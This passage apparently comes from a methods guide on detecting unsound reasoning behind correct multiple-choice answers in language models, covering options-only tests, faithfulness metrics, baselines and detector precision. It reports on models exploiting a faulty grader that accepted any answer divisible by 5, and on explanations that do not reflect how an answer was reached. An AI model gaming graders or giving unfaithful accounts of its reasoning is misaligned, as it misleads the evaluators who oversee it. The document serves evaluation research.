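Of the four changes, removing the question gives the results that are hardest to interpret. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested 12 models: three versions of Gemini 2.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet, Command R and R+, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 235B. They used 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate level). Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without written reasoning.

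Every model did better than random guessing when given only the answer options. GPT-5 got 55.7% correct on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without the question for four of the other models.

| Model | ARC, no reasoning | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, no reasoning | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
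| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |

When models saw only the answer options, reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 of 36 when they also saw the question. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high made its traces much longer but its accuracy only slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same trend.

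Balepur and colleagues then sorted 180 ARC traces from three models by strategy. A second author labelled 20 of them independently and agreed on 93%. The models used five strategies:

- recalling facts about the options
- ruling out options that are false in themselves
- noticing patterns, such as three of the four options being non-renewable resources
- guessing the missing question and answering it
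- using a shallow cue, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

When a model guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it answered wrongly. Shallow cues were associated with wrong answers on ARC (*p* = 0.002) but not detectably on MMLU (*p* = 0.53). The traces are only weak evidence of what the models did. GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the trace over 90% of the time, which shows that the trace and the answer usually agree, but not that the trace produced the answer.

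Someone who answers correctly without seeing the question may therefore still have reasoned soundly. The kinematics options are 20, 10, 5.0, 1.25 and 0.8 metres. Someone who picks 10 m because it is a round number uses none of the knowledge that the item tests. But someone who knows physics might notice that 20 is 4 × 5, 1.25 is 5 ÷ 4, 0.8 is 4 ÷ 5, and 10 is half of 20. From this they could reconstruct the triangle under the graph and answer 10 m, using much of that knowledge.

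A model that can answer without the question may still use it when it is given. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored much higher with the question than without it. But on SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same either way when they wrote no reasoning, so their ordinary scores there may depend a lot on the options.

The options-alone test works best for screening items. An evaluator can set aside the items that a model reliably answers without the question, then read the traces to find the faulty ones. In one ARC item about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" because the other options all belonged in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle instead.

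### Finding the model's own strong distractors

The stricter chosen-option difference needs the strongest rival, and for a model this may not be the misconception that tempts students.

*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that were current in December 2025 on 21 items about relative motion. The test was not yet public, so the models could not have memorised it. Each model answered every item 30 times. Average accuracy was 97% for Gemini 3 Flash, 89% for Gemini 3 Pro, 73% for GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off, and 62% for the 267 physics students who had taken the same test.

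| Item | GPT-5.2's most common wrong answer | Students' most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | C (100%) | B (9%) |
| 6 | B (13%) | B (43%) |
| 15 | E (93%) | A (30%) |
| 16 | A (70%) | C (24%) |
| 20 | B (47%) | A (42%) |

In 20 cases across the three models, a model got an item wrong at least once, and its most common wrong answer matched the students' in only 7 of those cases. The models' answers were also more concentrated on a single option than the students'. Most of the models' errors came from misreading the drawings, so a text-only test might give a closer match.

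Larger datasets show more overlap between models' and students' wrong answers. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, used 3,202 four-option questions and models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When a model picked a wrong letter, it was the wrong option that students chose most often 49% to 59% of the time, against 33% by chance. The probabilities that the larger models gave to the wrong options correlated with students' choices at 0.28 to 0.37. The correlation fell to between 0.13 and 0.18 when Liu and colleagues scored the text of each option separately, without showing the others.

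Asking a model to predict students' choices doesn't work much better. In *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026), the best of four models named the most common wrong answer on 47.9% of 236 mathematics problems, compared with 35.8% by chance. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models simulated whole groups of students, and the simulated students' most common choice matched the real students' on about 31% to 47% of items.

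To find each item's strong distractor, an evaluator should run the tested model many times with the options in different orders and take the wrong option it chooses most often. If the model never errs on an item, the evaluator can use the wrong option with the highest average probability. These runs must be separate from the ones used to test the measure, because otherwise the same random variation could affect both the choice of distractor and the result.

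### Comparing only correct answers

The chosen-option and correct-option differences are identical when the answer is correct, but the chosen-option difference is better to validate because an evaluator can later use it without an answer key.

Testing on a mix of right and wrong answers can make a poor measure look good. Angdembay and colleagues analysed a benchmark in which people had judged whether each explanation was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. Of the explanations judged unfaithful, 69% accompanied wrong answers. Whether the answer was wrong predicted unfaithfulness with an area under the curve of 0.696. None of the specialised metrics did better, although a language model prompted to judge the explanations reached 0.782.

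Among correct answers only, three of the metrics scored between 0.63 and 0.67, and the language-model judge reached 0.83. But two of the three reached that range only when interpreted in the opposite direction from the one intended. One of these measures how much the answer's probability changes when the evaluator deletes a step, on the assumption that a faithful explanation contains steps the answer depends on. Interpreted as intended, it scored 0.333, worse than chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved the problem can work out the answer again without the missing step, while a model defending a given answer cannot. An evaluator should decide whether a high or low value counts as a warning before looking at the labels.

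A less obvious case of the same problem occurs in one setting of Zhang and colleagues' study, where they trained models with a faulty marker that accepted any answer divisible by 5. The shortcut answers were those a proper marker rejected, while the comparison answers were correct. The high detection scores in that setting, up to 0.95, therefore don't show that the method can find unsound reasoning behind correct answers.

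### Beating simple baselines

A measure taken from inside the model is worth the trouble only if it adds something to cheaper signals. Four should always be in the comparison:

- the probability margin between the chosen option and the runner-up
- the confidence that the model states when asked
- the length of the reasoning trace
- the share of reordered versions in which the model chooses the same content

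One way to test the addition is a logistic regression, which predicts the odds that a correct answer is unsound:

log-odds(unsound) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × margin + *b*₂ × stated confidence + *b*₃ × length + *b*₄ × agreement + *b*₅ × new measure

The evaluator fits the equation with and without the last term and compares the areas under the curve on new questions. Both versions should include option length, letter and position. If reordering helped create the labels, agreement will predict them almost by definition, so the evaluator should leave agreement out of this comparison.

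Simple signals can detect unsound reasoning well. Zhang and colleagues tracked how early in its reasoning a small Qwen model became confident on mathematics problems, using several measures of confidence. Agreement among eight sampled answers gave an area under the curve of 0.70 when the prompt contained an open hint, and 0.92 when the model had learned to use a hidden one. Their own method, based on how concentrated the next-token probabilities were when they forced an answer, gave 0.78 and 0.87. It took about a third of a second per question instead of nearly four seconds, so a new measure can be useful for its speed even if it is no more accurate. Stated confidence gave 0.76 with the open hint but 0.41 with the hidden one.

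A model may also be confident early because the question is easy. Models often settle on answers to easy questions before writing anything, as DeepSeek-R1 did in Boppana and colleagues' study. A threshold set on hard mathematics problems could therefore flag many easy questions that the model knows how to answer.

Even a more sophisticated measure can depend on the trace's length. One metric in Angdembay and colleagues' study counted the reasoning steps that the earlier text did not support. When they divided this count by the total number of steps, the metric no longer distinguished faithful from unfaithful explanations.

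### Holding out items, models and shortcuts

All versions of an item should be in the same set, either the one used to tune the measure or the one used to test it. If the sloping graph is in one set and the flat graph in the other, the measure can succeed because it was tuned to that item, even if it doesn't detect unsound reasoning. Attention heads, layers and cut-offs also have to be chosen using only the tuning set.

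The test should include at least one model and one type of shortcut not used in the tuning. Angdembay and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal representations of hinted mathematics answers, then applied them to the explanations that people had judged. The classifiers carried over to explanations of wrong answers in Llama 3.1 8B, with an average area of 0.62 across layers, but not in Qwen 2.5 7B (0.48).

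They also tried an easier way to make examples, by telling a model the right answer and having it write a justification. Classifiers could recognise these justifications in all seven models tested, but did not work reliably on the human-judged explanations. A high score on artificial examples may therefore reflect how the evaluator produced them.

Researchers should test the measure separately on held-out prompt formats, and they still need to test it on held-out larger models. When Rosenthal and colleagues varied the labels and punctuation on V\*Bench, the accuracy of GPT-5.2-mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%. A measure that depends on how cleanly a model selects a letter could also shift with the prompt format.

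### Intervening on the trace

The final step is to change the measured quantity and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the evaluator measures an attention head's attention to the answer 10 m, and the model gives that answer only when a professor recommends it. The evaluator can replace the head's attention pattern with the one from the run without the recommendation, as Sun and colleagues did with persuasive appeals. If the model returns to its earlier answer, the recommendation affected the answer through that attention pattern. The same replacement should not change the answer when the model could solve the item unaided, and a random change of the same size should have much less effect in both cases.

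Testing written reasoning requires other methods. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes restarting a trace from different points, after the prompt has included a hint, to find which sentences carry the hint's effect on the final answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses attention masks to compare the model's ordinary answer with two others, one that it can reach only through its written reasoning and one that it takes directly from the prompt. An answer taken directly from the prompt is not necessarily unsound, since the model may have reasoned in its layers without writing out the steps.

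A measure can fail this step and still help detect unsound reasoning, because a by-product of such reasoning can correlate with it. But there is less reason to expect that correlation to hold for a new model or a new kind of prompt.

### What a moderately accurate detector can do

Suppose a model gives 1,000 correct answers, 100 of them based on unsound reasoning, and a detector separates the two groups with an area under the curve of 0.70. We estimated the same figure earlier for attention in *Mind's Eye*, but for telling right answers from wrong ones, which may be easier. The 10% share of unsound answers is plausible because people judged the explanations of about 14% of correct answers unfaithful in the benchmark that Angdembay and colleagues analysed.

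If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an area under the ROC curve of 0.70 puts their averages 0.74 standard deviations apart. A cut-off that flags 20% of sound answers lies 0.84 standard deviations above the sound average. The share of unsound answers above it is Φ(0.74 − 0.84) ≈ 0.46. Among 100 unsound and 900 sound answers, the detector therefore flags 46 unsound answers and misses 54. It also flags 180 sound ones, so only about one in five flagged answers is unsound.

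| Area under the curve | False-alarm rate | Unsound answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 20% | 46 | 180 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 5% | 18 | 45 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 83 | 180 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 5% | 57 | 45 | 56% |

The flag is good enough for deciding which answers to check first. A reviewer who reads the 226 flagged answers will find about 46 unsound ones, compared with 23 in a random sample of the same size. If many flags fall on one item, its wording and options are also worth inspecting. But a flag is not enough evidence to mark an individual answer as unsound, and discarding all the flagged answers would remove about four sound ones for every unsound one. An unflagged answer may also be unsound, as 7% of them are.

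It is tempting to use the detector to estimate how often a model reasons unsoundly:

share unsound = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.226 − 0.20) ÷ (0.46 − 0.20) = 0.10, which is correct. But if the false-alarm rate on the new questions were 22%, the estimate from the same flags would be only 2.5%. The estimate is usable only if the evaluator has measured both rates on very similar questions.

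The area is also uncertain. With 100 unsound and 900 sound answers, a measured area of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.76. With only 20 unsound answers, the interval would be about 0.57 to 0.83.

### Signs that a measure has failed

Some results should lead an evaluator to drop a measure or rebuild it:

- It separates right answers from wrong ones but gives sound and unsound correct answers the same scores, so it probably tracks only the choice.
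- Its effect vanishes after controlling for the length, letter or position of the chosen option.
- A classifier that sees only the question does equally well, which suggests that the measure reflects difficulty.
- High scores mean unsound reasoning in one model and sound reasoning in another.
- It detects answers that follow a professor's hint but not answers that stay at 10 m when the graph becomes flat.
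- It works only with a head, layer or cut-off that the evaluator picked after seeing the test results.
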